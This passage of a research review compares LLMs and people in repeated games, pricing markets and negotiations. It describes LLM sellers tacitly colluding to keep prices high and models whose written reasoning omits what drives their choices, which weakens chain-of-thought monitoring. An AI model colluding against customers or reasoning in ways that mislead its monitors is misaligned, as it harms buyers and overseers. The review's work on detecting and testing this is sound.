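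The estimates for the AI also rest on few informative choices. In the group that chatted with the AI before every round, only 16.1 per cent of rounds came after a defection in the same game, compared with 28.5 per cent in the human pairs. Each person played 30 rounds, so about five rounds per person were informative with the AI and nine with another person. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge the problem and say the shares describe play that is consistent with a strategy and don't prove what someone would do after a defection.

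A direct count is consistent with the estimates. When people could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round, they did not punish its defections at all in 67.9 per cent of cases. There is no matching figure for human pairs, so the count can't confirm that people were more lenient with the AI. A better test would make the AI defect once in every game and compare people's responses with how they respond when a human partner defects.

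### Who made the promises?

Anwar and Georgalos also analysed what the players wrote. GPT-5.2 stated a rule for how it would play, such as tit-for-tat, in 98 per cent of the chats before a game. People did so in 21 per cent of those chats, and in 3 per cent when they could talk before every round. People wrote more about payoffs and credibility to the AI than to other people, whose messages were typically two words long. The shorter time limit may partly explain this.

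According to the paper, participants nearly always keep their promises to cooperate but carry out only half of their threats to punish. The threat figure comes from 108 cases in which the partner had just defected. But according to the appendix, people made only about 14 of the 558 threats in that group, so GPT-5.2 must have made the threat in at least 94 of the 108 cases. GPT-5.2 also made most of the promises of conditional cooperation. We can therefore learn little from these results about whether people keep their word to a machine. In human pairs, people who announced a commitment cooperated in 84.6 per cent of their next choices, compared with about 78 per cent for people who did not.

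The result for threats does not necessarily mean GPT-5.2 was bluffing either. A message such as "if you defect, I will defect next round" may be a warning about the next defection, which a player can send while forgiving the last one. When the model said it would play tit-for-tat in the chat-every-round games, its next choice was consistent with that 89 per cent of the time. So people could learn fairly reliably from the chat how their partner would respond, while in the games without chat they had to work this out for themselves.

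### Lower cooperation with machines

In another study, *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated less with the AI agents. Participants felt guilty about exploiting a person but not an AI. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the earlier American results with new ones from Japan.

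Each participant played one round of either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player.

| Percentage who... | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
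|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicted cooperation (prisoner's dilemma) | 59 | 51 | 48 | 45 |
| cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |
| chose 70 points each after their partner trusted them | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |

The last row is the most informative because the second player already knows that the partner has cooperated. Distrust therefore can't explain why two-thirds of the Americans took all 100 points from an AI that had trusted them, while only a quarter took them all from a person. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, while Japanese participants rated theirs at 2.5.

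Karpus and colleagues conclude that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan. The trust game provides good evidence that the two countries differ, but Japanese participants also returned an AI's trust less often than a person's, by 10 percentage points. That gap was not statistically significant, so it could be chance or a smaller version of the American effect. The AI was not an LLM, and simply cooperated with the same probability as people in the same role.

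Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had people play single-round games without feedback. Participants made one choice for a human partner and another in case an early version of ChatGPT decided on the partner's behalf. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 56 per cent with people and 49 per cent with ChatGPT. Participants moving first were also less willing to trust ChatGPT, at 62 per cent compared with 74 per cent for people. Making the two choices side by side may have encouraged participants to treat the partners differently.

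People cooperated less with ChatGPT in these games even though a real person received its earnings, so they were not doing so just because a machine has no use for money. They rated ChatGPT as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, and said they cared less about equality when it made the decision. Distrust and reduced concern for equality may both have contributed to the lower cooperation. The distrust was misplaced in the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT always cooperated.

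People's predictions about LLMs can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player beauty contest. Their average guess was 29 against two people and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed zero, the Nash equilibrium, rose from 4.2 per cent against people to 15.3 per cent against the LLMs. Of the 11 students who guessed zero against the LLMs, six said they expected the models to reason their way to it, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that all three players would share the prize.

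In fact, both LLMs guessed 50, so any student who guessed below 50 won. The students always faced people first, so some of the change may reflect practice with the game. The difference was no longer significant when Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded the one session in which the game against people was the first task. Even so, the students' explanations show that some people expect an LLM to be more rational than a person, so a model that copied human play would surprise them.

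### What talk and repetition change

The experiments that found lower cooperation with machines lasted a single round and had no chat, whereas Anwar and Georgalos's participants met the same partner repeatedly and most of them could chat. Repetition gives even a selfish person a reason to treat a machine well, because the machine may stop cooperating if they defect. In the single-round trust game, by contrast, an American who exploited the AI gained 30 points and risked no retaliation.

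People may therefore feel no more obligation to GPT-5.2 than to the simpler AI, and may cooperate with it because they earn more by doing so. If so, they should defect more often against an LLM than against a person when they know a round is the last. Dvorak and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to repeated play, which they expect might also correct people's mistaken beliefs about an AI partner.

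Repetition alone did not make everyone cooperate, since 40 per cent of people who played GPT-5.2 without chat seem to have defected throughout. To cooperate, a selfish player also has to believe that the partner is likely enough to respond in kind. Reading the partner's rule before the first round gives the player a reason to believe this, whereas a player who has to learn the rule from play needs several games and loses points along the way.

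Anwar and Georgalos describe two other studies in which communication increased cooperation. Crandall and colleagues found in 2018 that pre-written messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines, to the level of human pairs. Niszczota and colleagues found that communication raised cooperation with LLMs even in single-round games, where defecting always earns more. Communication must therefore do something besides help people agree on a profitable plan. It might make them feel bound by what they have said, or lead them to care more about their partner.

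The experiments also differ in their dates, countries and participants. Greater familiarity with LLMs is one possible reason for the higher cooperation in 2026, but Dvorak and colleagues found that people reacted to ChatGPT similarly whether or not they had used it before. An experiment that varied the partner, the chat and the number of rounds separately would show which of them matters.

### What do people want from an LLM partner?

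One sign of what people want from an LLM is whether they let it act for them. Dvorak and colleagues let some participants hand their decisions to ChatGPT. They delegated 38 per cent of the time when the other player would know and 41 per cent when the other player would not. They were most willing to delegate the decision to trust someone, and least willing to delegate in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too. They rated delegation as slightly more appropriate than inappropriate. But delegating saved them from writing a justification, so some may have done it to avoid that work.

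ChatGPT's choices in the prisoner's dilemma were not in the interest of the people it represented. Each player received 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 8 and the cooperator 1. ChatGPT always cooperated, and people cooperated with it 49 per cent of the time. A person it represented could therefore expect 0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 1 = 2.96, while the other player could expect 6.53. If ChatGPT had always defected and the other players had cooperated just as often, the person could have expected 5.45. People therefore have good reason not to hire an agent like this, even if they might gladly deal with one.

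According to Anwar and Georgalos, Qin and colleagues' review of 163 studies found that people prefer an AI to a human only when they see the AI as more capable and feel no need for personal treatment. This suggests that people value an AI for its ability rather than its resemblance to a person. The finding is about general preferences, so it doesn't show whether people think an AI partner should forgive a broken promise or retaliate.

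### The case for behaving like people

The best argument for human-like behaviour is that it makes coordination easier. In one of Dvorak and colleagues' games, two players each chose one of five planets and earned more if they chose the same one. No planet was better than another, so players had to guess which one their partner would choose. People picked the most popular planet 69 per cent of the time with a human partner and 60 per cent with ChatGPT. ChatGPT rarely picked it, and average earnings fell when it took part.

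Many everyday conventions work the same way, such as who speaks first or what counts as an equal share. A partner that follows them is easier to deal with than one that has to explain itself every time. In Akata and colleagues' study, for instance, participants coordinated better with a version of GPT-4 that predicted their moves before choosing its own, and they mistook it for a person more often. But the benefit in these cases comes from knowing what people will do, and a model can use that knowledge to adapt to people without copying the rest of their behaviour.

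An LLM that copied people more generally would also copy their faults. If it returned trust as often as the Americans did with other people, it would take everything from one in four of the people who trusted it. In a repeated game with a known end, it would learn to defect in the last rounds. Fine-tuning on human choices may improve a digital twin, but it would teach an assistant these habits.

An LLM that copies only part of human behavior may also lack the flexibility that makes human habits work. Zheng and colleagues found that LLMs use human rules of thumb, such as changing strategy after a bad result, but apply them more rigidly than people do and adjust less when the game changes. They recommend training models to understand their opponents and the context better, which is a different goal from making them more human.

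Human-like behaviour can also mislead people about what they are dealing with. When participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision, they behaved as they did towards people. Independent judges who saw only the choices did better than chance at identifying ChatGPT's in just one of the five games. A company could therefore get more cooperation by hiding its use of an LLM, but people might not have cooperated on the same terms if they had known. Dvorak and colleagues think disclosure should come with measures that increase public trust, such as rigorous independent testing.

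Anwar and Georgalos's results suggest that a company can tell people they are dealing with an AI and still get their cooperation. Participants knew they were playing against an AI, yet they cooperated about 84 per cent of the time after a chat. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people needed only an AI that agreed on a rule and kept to it, not emotional language or human-like cues. They did not test whether such cues would have raised cooperation further, but their evidence favours making an LLM partner consistent and open about being an AI over making it resemble a person.

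### Can a partner be too cooperative?

A partner that always cooperates is easy to predict and exploit. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, a co-author of the 2021 experiments, warns that people will use a robot selfishly once they realise it will cooperate no matter what. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that if regulations require AI systems to cooperate with every individual user, exploiting these systems may become normal, and the benefits people expect from working with AI may disappear.

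An LLM can avoid this by cooperating conditionally. The table gives the points a person can expect with different partners, using Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs and δ = 0.8.

| Partner's strategy | Person always cooperates | Person defects once, then cooperates | Person always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 157 | 185 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 133 | 105 |
| Grim trigger | 150 | 37 | 105 |

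A person gains by defecting against a partner that always cooperates, but not against one that plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Tit-for-tat still lets someone who has made a mistake recover most of the loss, but a person who defects once against grim trigger and then tries to make peace ends up with only 37 points. GPT-5.2's play was closest to tit-for-tat in every group, which may help explain why cooperating with it was worthwhile.

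Conditional cooperation does not suit every kind of work. An LLM tutor or medical assistant that withheld help from rude users would be punishing the people it is supposed to serve, who might not know why. Retaliation is easier to justify when an LLM negotiates for someone who would be harmed if the other side exploited it. Even then, the LLM should be able to explain what it will do and how the other side can restore cooperation.

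After a long record of cooperation, people may also stop checking whether an LLM is taking advantage of them. The next version may behave differently, as the fall in cooperation between some of OpenAI's small models shows. If the new version always defected, a person who kept cooperating would earn nothing in the game above, while a person playing tit-for-tat would lose only the first round and could expect 68 points in total. The leniency that Anwar and Georgalos's participants seem to have shown towards GPT-5.2 is therefore safe only while the model stays the same. An agent that states its rule at the start of each new interaction would warn people of a change, provided the new version still does what it says.

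## What can repeated games reveal about a model's capabilities?

Repeated games can show that a model has an ability, but rarely that it lacks one. Suppose a model beats rock-paper-scissors bots more often than people do, and a safety team wants to know whether it could also outmaneuver people in business deals. The team has to infer from the wins that the model can predict an opponent, and then that it could do the same outside the game, and either inference could be wrong.

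### From play to ability

A high score is strong evidence of some ability because it is hard to get by chance. A player who chooses at random in 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors wins 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, so a player with 150 wins has almost certainly found a pattern. But the score does not show how the player found it. For instance, a model might rely on the written list of past rounds and do much worse without it.

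A model may score low because it lacks the ability being tested, because it has no reason to use it, or because it recognises the game as a test and holds back. For example, GPT-4 could predict an alternating partner in the Battle of the Sexes, but its ordinary games did not show this. A model's best result across the prompts tried is therefore a lower bound on its ability, and a better prompt or a stronger incentive may raise that bound.

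The step from ability to real consequences is shorter when the game resembles work that people already give to models, such as setting prices.

### When LLMs set prices

Two shops that sell similar products are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both cut their prices. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, can learn to collude this way without communicating. Those programs need long training first, whereas an LLM can start setting prices immediately.

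Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 each run a shop for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make, and shop i's sales depended on both prices:

q_i = 100 × e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p_1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_2)/0.25) + 1].

Its profit was (p_i − 1) × q_i. The Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, while a single owner of both shops would charge 1.92. If the shops could charge only these two prices, the formula would give the following profits per round.

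| Profit for a shop that charges... | Other shop charges 1.92 | Other shop charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 34 | 12 |
| 1.47 | 37 | 22 |

The shops could charge any price. If one charges 1.92, the other's most profitable price is about 1.66, which earns it 41 for as long as the first shop does not react.

In each round, the model saw both shops' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with its notes from the previous round. The prompt instructed it to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest cooperating or mention that the competitor was a program. The two copies could not exchange messages.

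Fish and colleagues tested two prompts in 21 games each, and prices settled above 1.47 with both. When the prompt warned against actions that undermine profitability, profits came close to the maximum of 34. When the prompt instead included a hint that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6. GPT-4 also stated that lower prices sell more in 20 out of 20 tests without the hint, so the hint probably changed the model's focus rather than its knowledge.

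Telling the model to prefer earlier profits to later ones barely changed the price, although Feinberg and Husted found that discounting the future reduced collusion among people. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency as GPT-4 when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first prompt in February 2026. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, about 43 per cent of the way from the equilibrium profit to the maximum.

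Before pairing the models, Fish and colleagues checked whether each one could set a sensible price. As the only seller in a market, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs, while four other models of the time never did. They checked this because a model that prices badly can look as if it is competing fairly. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran similar markets with nine models, and five of the six open ones earned less than the equilibrium profit when there were two sellers. These low profits are a sign of bad pricing and don't show that the models would compete fairly if they were better at it.

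Sellers in real markets also differ from one another more than two copies of one model do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents built on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing how far ahead the prompt told it to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
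|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, and so did adding a fourth or fifth seller. But prices were highest with three sellers, and giving one agent a smaller model barely lowered prices, because that agent followed the other's lead. Sellers can also collude without fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to make divided the market between them.

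All these results come from simulations. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too recent to have produced public data at scale. The evidence from real markets is about other pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did. LLMs could plausibly have the same effect, but nobody has measured it yet.

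### Reading the model's reasoning

A monitor could try to catch collusion by reading what a model writes before choosing a price. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the chance to read a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this opportunity is fragile because changes in training or design could lead models to stop reasoning in text that people can follow.

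A model's written reasoning may also differ from what drives its choices. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by planting hints in questions. According to Lee and Park, reasoning models acknowledged using the hints less than 20 per cent of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found mismatches even without planted hints. What a model leaves out may depend on the subject. In an experiment described in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

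Written reasoning can still influence what a model does. Fish and colleagues tested this by returning to an early round of a finished game, replacing the model's plans with a new sentence, and having it choose a price again. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. Both versions also erased the model's other notes, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but each test changed only one round.

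Fish and colleagues also fitted a simple behavioural model, which requires only the prices. For the prompt that led to the highest prices, it is

next price = constant + 0.48 × own last price + 0.10 × competitor's last price.

If the competitor permanently lowers its price by 0.10, the model lowers its own by 0.01 in the next round and by about 0.02 in the long run. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a reward-and-punishment scheme, but the punishment looks too mild to deter price cuts. A shop that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would push the other shop's price down only to about 1.87, and would still earn 39 a round instead of 34. GPT-4 might react more sharply to a large cut than to the small price changes in these games, but a monitor would have to stage a large cut to find out.

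Lee and Park compared the two kinds of evidence by identifying the factors cited in each model's reasoning, then testing whether those factors helped to predict what happened next in the market. GPT-5's stated reasons matched its behaviour best, yet it earned more than the equilibrium profit with both two and three sellers, so accurate reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices. In markets with two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 98 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, and its stated reasons matched its behaviour less closely than the median.

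Sonnet's poor match does not necessarily mean its reasoning was misleading. Two sellers may hold a steady high price because each expects the other to retaliate. Their prices hardly move, so a statistical test is unlikely to detect that they respond to each other. The study was also small, with six runs per model in the three-seller markets, and some of its scores do not follow from its formula. In one run where all six links between the sellers matched, the formula gives a score of 1, but the paper reports 0.68.

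Wang and colleagues suggest adding behavioural models, such as the programs they discovered, to the tools for monitoring LLMs. These programs are fitted to an LLM's choices, so omissions in its written reasoning cannot make them misleading, but they could be misleading if the LLM played differently in tests than in ordinary use. Someone monitoring an LLM could also fit a program to one version and test how well it predicts the next version's choices. If the predictions became much worse, the LLM's way of playing would have changed, even if its average score had not. But the program can only describe situations like those in its data, so it may fail to predict how the LLM would respond to a new incentive.

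### What the human comparison adds

Comparing a model with people shows when it becomes more capable than the people it interacts with. A model's win rate of 45 per cent against a bot is hard to interpret until researchers know how often people beat the same bot.

A model that plays like a person can still be unsafe, because people can keep prices high at their customers' expense. Fish and colleagues describe a study of managers by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which those with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while less skilled managers got into more price wars and earned less. An LLM that priced like the skilled managers would cost customers money. It could also do more damage than any one manager if thousands of sellers used it, because it would price the same way in every market.

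The skill that lets a model play better than people could also make it a better partner, as Wang and colleagues point out, so playing better doesn't prove that the model is harmful.

### Could LLMs outmanoeuvre people in negotiations?

Wang and colleagues also warn that LLMs could use models of their opponents to outmanoeuvre people in negotiations. Their study did not test this, since its LLMs played only rock-paper-scissors against bots.

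In principle, a better model of the other party can be worth a lot in a negotiation. Suppose a seller has an item that cost 60 and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer who will pay up to either 80 or 100, with equal probability. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit can charge 80 and be sure of a sale. A seller who has learned from earlier dealings to guess the limit correctly 90 per cent of the time can charge the guessed limit.

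| Seller | Seller's expected profit | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Charges 80 to everyone | 20 | 10 |
| Guesses the limit, 90 per cent correctly | 28 | 1 |

The buyer loses slightly more than the seller gains, because a wrong guess sometimes prevents the sale.

Success at rock-paper-scissors is weak evidence that LLMs could guess the most a buyer would pay. The models had up to 300 rounds to find a bot's rule, but a buyer may meet the seller only a few times and can bluff or walk away. Predicting people may also be a different skill from predicting bots. Post-training tends to make models worse at predicting people's later moves in bargaining and negotiation, but this doesn't show whether an assistant predicts people worse than a human negotiator would.

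In Affonso's study, models bargained with each other over how to divide a sum. Their demands mostly fell between 32 and 51 per cent, however cooperative they were in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that readily cooperates in that game will not necessarily concede more in a negotiation. These demands may be much lower than what the models could get from a person.

A direct test would have people negotiate for real money with LLMs and with skilled human negotiators. It would need to measure how well each negotiator estimates the other side's limit, as well as who gets the better deal, because a good deal could also come from persistence or persuasive writing.

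### Tracking ability and disposition separately

A model's ability is the best it can do when conditions call for it, and its disposition is what it tends to do under ordinary instructions. Models can be similar in one and very different in the other. For example, the models Affonso tested differed enormously in how much they cooperated, but the highest score for strategic depth, which includes reasoning in the beauty contest, was only 1.7 times the lowest.

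Researchers could track both by running the same set of games on every new version of a model. The table shows what the set might include.

| Skill | Test of ability | Test of disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for a known last round | Tell the model to maximise its own points | See whether it defects at the end without that instruction |
| Predicting an opponent | Ask it to predict the moves of people and increasingly complex bots | See whether it exploits a partner who always cooperates |
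| Setting prices | Make it the only seller | Have it compete with copies of itself and with other models |
| Negotiating | Ask it to estimate the other side's limit | See how much of the gain it demands |

Suppose a new version of a model predicts people better than the old one but treats cooperative partners just as well. It has become more able to exploit people, but no more inclined to. The added ability still matters because a small change to the model's instructions might be enough to change its behaviour, as it was in the pricing experiments.

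The battery should use the same prompts and opponents each time, and enough games to distinguish a real change from chance. Affonso ran between 56 and 616 cooperation trials per model. With 56 independent yes-or-no results, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so only a large change would be detectable.

Cooperation between sellers harms their customers, so a rise in cooperation is not always good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the most cooperative models in Affonso's games and the most collusive in Lee and Park's markets. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which LLMs that could communicate with each other did so to collude.

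Affonso designed the 38 games so that others could rerun them on new models, and claims that no current deployment framework tracks whether this kind of behaviour changes between versions. A framework that Fish and other colleagues published in 2025 could help. It measures both what LLMs can do in economic settings and what they tend to do, including how readily they charge high prices. Asking the model cannot replace such tests. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

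## What evidence would show that a comparison holds?

A comparison between LLMs and people supports a particular use only if it measures what that use depends on and could have produced a result that counted against that use. The table applies these two conditions to the three uses.

| Use | What to measure | Test | Result that would count against the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | How people's choices change when the rules change, and how much people differ from one another | Register the LLM's predictions for new rules, then run the experiment with people | The predictions miss by more than a margin set in advance, or a simple formula does just as well |
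| Behavioural alignment | What people expect and want from an LLM partner, and how well they do with it | Ask people before they play, then have them play with the LLM and with other people | The LLM surprises people, costs them points, or loses them to another partner when they can choose |
| Monitoring | The best a model can do, and what it does under ordinary instructions | Try several prompts, strong incentives and unfamiliar opponents on every new version | Another prompt or opponent brings out an ability that the earlier tests missed |

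Gao and Raffo similarly recommend checking twins' average choices, variability over time and responses to experimental conditions before using an LLM in place of people.

### A matched experiment

One experiment could supply much of this evidence if it gave people and LLMs the same instructions, payoffs and feedback, and let them see the same amount of the history. Wang and colleagues' experiment did not meet the last condition, because only the LLMs could read a list of all past rounds. Giving the list to half of the people and half of the LLMs would show how much it affects each group's behavior.

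The LLM and the people also need to have similar experience with the game. People learn over a series of games, while an LLM starts from scratch each time unless the prompt includes its earlier games. Researchers can either include those games or compare the LLM only with people playing for the first time.

| Pairing | What researchers learn from it |
|---|---|
| People with people | How people play, which is the benchmark for a twin |
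| LLMs with LLMs | Whether a simulated group develops as a human group does |
| People with LLMs | How each treats the other |
| People or LLMs with scripted opponents | How each responds to the same moves |

Scripted opponents are necessary because players otherwise help create the histories they respond to. A player who often defects meets more retaliation than a generous one, so the two face different situations even if they started with identical partners.

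Researchers should test values of the continuation probability δ on both sides of the thresholds at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium and then risk dominant. With the payoffs from the first section (37, 30, 17 and 0), cooperation is neither at δ = 0.2, only an equilibrium at 0.5, and both at 0.8. A good twin would reproduce how much people's cooperation changes between these values. A game of exactly five rounds could be compared with δ = 0.8, which has the same expected length. Researchers should draw the random game lengths once and use them for every pairing, because an unusually long game can raise cooperation in the next one.

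Researchers also need to check that the models chose the recorded moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined their own earlier study of seven LLMs and found that some reasoning models had reached the limit on reply length before giving an answer. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded these empty replies as defections, which affected 78 per cent of the moves recorded for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Cooperation across all the models fell to 76 per cent over the game in the recorded data, but stayed between 89 and 95 per cent among genuine replies. Readers of the uncorrected data could have mistaken a software fault for a human-like breakdown of cooperation.

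### Checking for recall

A model may play well because it recognises a famous game. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the moves "green" and "brown" to make this less likely, but a model can still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. Renaming the moves is the easiest of several checks, and it isn't enough on its own.

Another check is to paraphrase the rules and see whether the result changes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two models play a bluffing game with three descriptions of the same rules. Each player received a secret number from 1 to 6, claimed a number at least that high, and decided which of the opponent's claims to challenge. When its secret number was 3 or lower, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58 or 59 per cent of the time under every description. GPT-4o mini bluffed 8 per cent of the time under the original description and 67 and 65 per cent under the other two. Depending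 on the wording, a researcher could have concluded that GPT-4o mini bluffs much less than Haiku or slightly more.

The descriptions were not perfectly equivalent, however. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the permitted claims more prominently. The experiment also had just ten games per model and description.

In theory, multiplying every payoff by ten should not affect cooperation. The lower threshold for cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P), stays at 0.35 whether the temptation is 37 points or 370. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which covers 12,000 pairs of players in five languages, found that scale did affect cooperation, and that the effect depended on the model and the language. When people take the same test, the money they can earn should stay constant, because otherwise they may be reacting to higher stakes.

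A more revealing check is to change the payoffs so that defecting, the standard answer, becomes wrong. Suppose R rises from 30 to 40 and S from 0 to 20, while T stays at 37 and P at 17. Cooperating now earns more whatever the partner does. A model that still defects has probably recalled the standard answer or misread the payoffs.

Teo suggests searching large public collections of text and code before the experiment to confirm that a supposedly new game does not appear in them. This makes it harder to dismiss an awkward result by claiming that the model must have seen the game. However, a search for the exact payoffs would miss a familiar game presented with different numbers, and few developers publish all their training data.

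The best safeguard when testing a twin is to register its predictions before collecting any human data, because no model can have been trained on results that do not exist yet. The registration should fix the model version, the prompt, how invalid answers will be handled and the largest acceptable error. Otherwise researchers could try models and prompts until one happened to match the human data. They also have to run the tests they registered. Affonso registered tests with different cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them at scale, so we don't know how much the cooperation rates depend on the wording.

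### Comparing distributions

Two groups can have the same average with very different members, so researchers need a measure of how far apart whole distributions are. Two common ones start from F(x), the share of players who contribute x tokens or fewer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the human and LLM shares:

D = max |F_people(x) − F_LLM(x)|.

The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps over the whole range:

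W = ∫ |F_people(x) − F_LLM(x)| dx.

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of tokens by which contributions would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half the people in a public goods game contribute nothing and the other half contribute all 20 tokens.

| LLM contributions | Gap in averages | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 tokens |
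| Half contribute 2, half contribute 18 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 tokens |

The second group of LLMs is clearly more like the people, but only the Wasserstein distance reflects this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance has a simple scale from 0 to 1, though, so it makes sense to report both.

In Teo's public goods experiment, the average Wasserstein distance between Qwen models and people was 4.5 to 6.5 tokens, depending on model size, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.40 to 0.52. Two random samples of 96 people from the same population would, 95 per cent of the time, have a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance below about 0.20. The 0.20 figure assumes that people choose independently, which is reasonable only in round 1, before group members have reacted to each other.

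Researchers also need to compare an LLM's distance from people with that of something simpler, such as the random players in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' study. On the lattice with changing neighbours, the random players were closer to people than the LLMs were, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.125 compared with 0.136.

### Comparing responses and change over rounds

Even when their distributions match perfectly, people and LLMs may still react differently to a partner. Researchers should therefore compare how often each cooperates after the four possible outcomes of the previous round: both cooperated, only the player did, only the partner did, or neither did. They should report the four differences separately, because a model that forgives too readily and reciprocates too little could still match people's average cooperation rate.

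A correlation between the human and LLM averages over rounds is a weak test of whether the two change in the same way, because any two series that start high and fall will be correlated. A harder test is whether the changes from one round to the next are also correlated. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found correlations of 0.44 to 0.62 between the levels of cooperation but only 0.15 to 0.36 between the changes, so their LLMs matched the broad trend better than the changes from round to round.

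The average also can't show whether individuals change gradually or suddenly. If another tenth of the people switched to permanent defection in each round of a ten-round game, average cooperation would fall by 10 percentage points a round, though nobody's behaviour would change gradually. An LLM whose chance of cooperating fell by 10 points a round would produce the same average, but unlike these people, it would often cooperate again after defecting. Counting how often players return to cooperation would reveal this difference.

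### Teo's four tests

Teo proposes four tests of the recall hypothesis, all of which examine how a player's choices deviate from fully rational ones.

| Test | What Teo expects of people | What the test could separate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | The deviation varies with features such as the type of game, the stakes or whether the opponent is identifiable (p < 0.05) | Systematic behaviour from random error |
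| Distributional asymmetry | Deviations lean in the direction a proposed mechanism predicts (skewness beyond 0.5) | A mechanism such as loss aversion from errors that are equally likely in both directions |
| Path-dependence | A choice depends on the player's own previous choice, after allowing for the state of the game | A player influenced by earlier rounds from one who applies a fixed answer |
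| Paraphrase-robustness | The deviation stays stable over at least five wordings (coefficient of variation below 0.2) | A stable tendency from a reaction to particular words |

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Teo predicts that LLMs will not show path-dependence and that their answers will vary with the wording.

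The threshold for asymmetry is too easy to pass when players have only two options. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, any cooperation is a deviation. A player who cooperates at random 30 per cent of the time has a skewness of (1 − 0.6)/√(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.87, even without loss aversion or any other mechanism.

Whether a player counts as path-dependent depends on how the state of the game is defined. If the state is the partner's last move, GPT-4 already behaves as Teo expects people to. It kept defecting against a partner who had defected once, so its own previous choice helped to predict its next one. A person who plays tit-for-tat would fail the same test, because the partner's last move fully determines that person's choice.

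LLMs can also give stable answers. Across the three descriptions of the bluffing game, the coefficient of variation in the bluff rate was about 0.01 for Claude Haiku and 0.72 for GPT-4o mini. These figures are only a rough guide, since Teo's test calls for five wordings and uses the deviation instead of the rate. Haiku might have a consistent tendency to bluff, or it might recall the same answer under every description.

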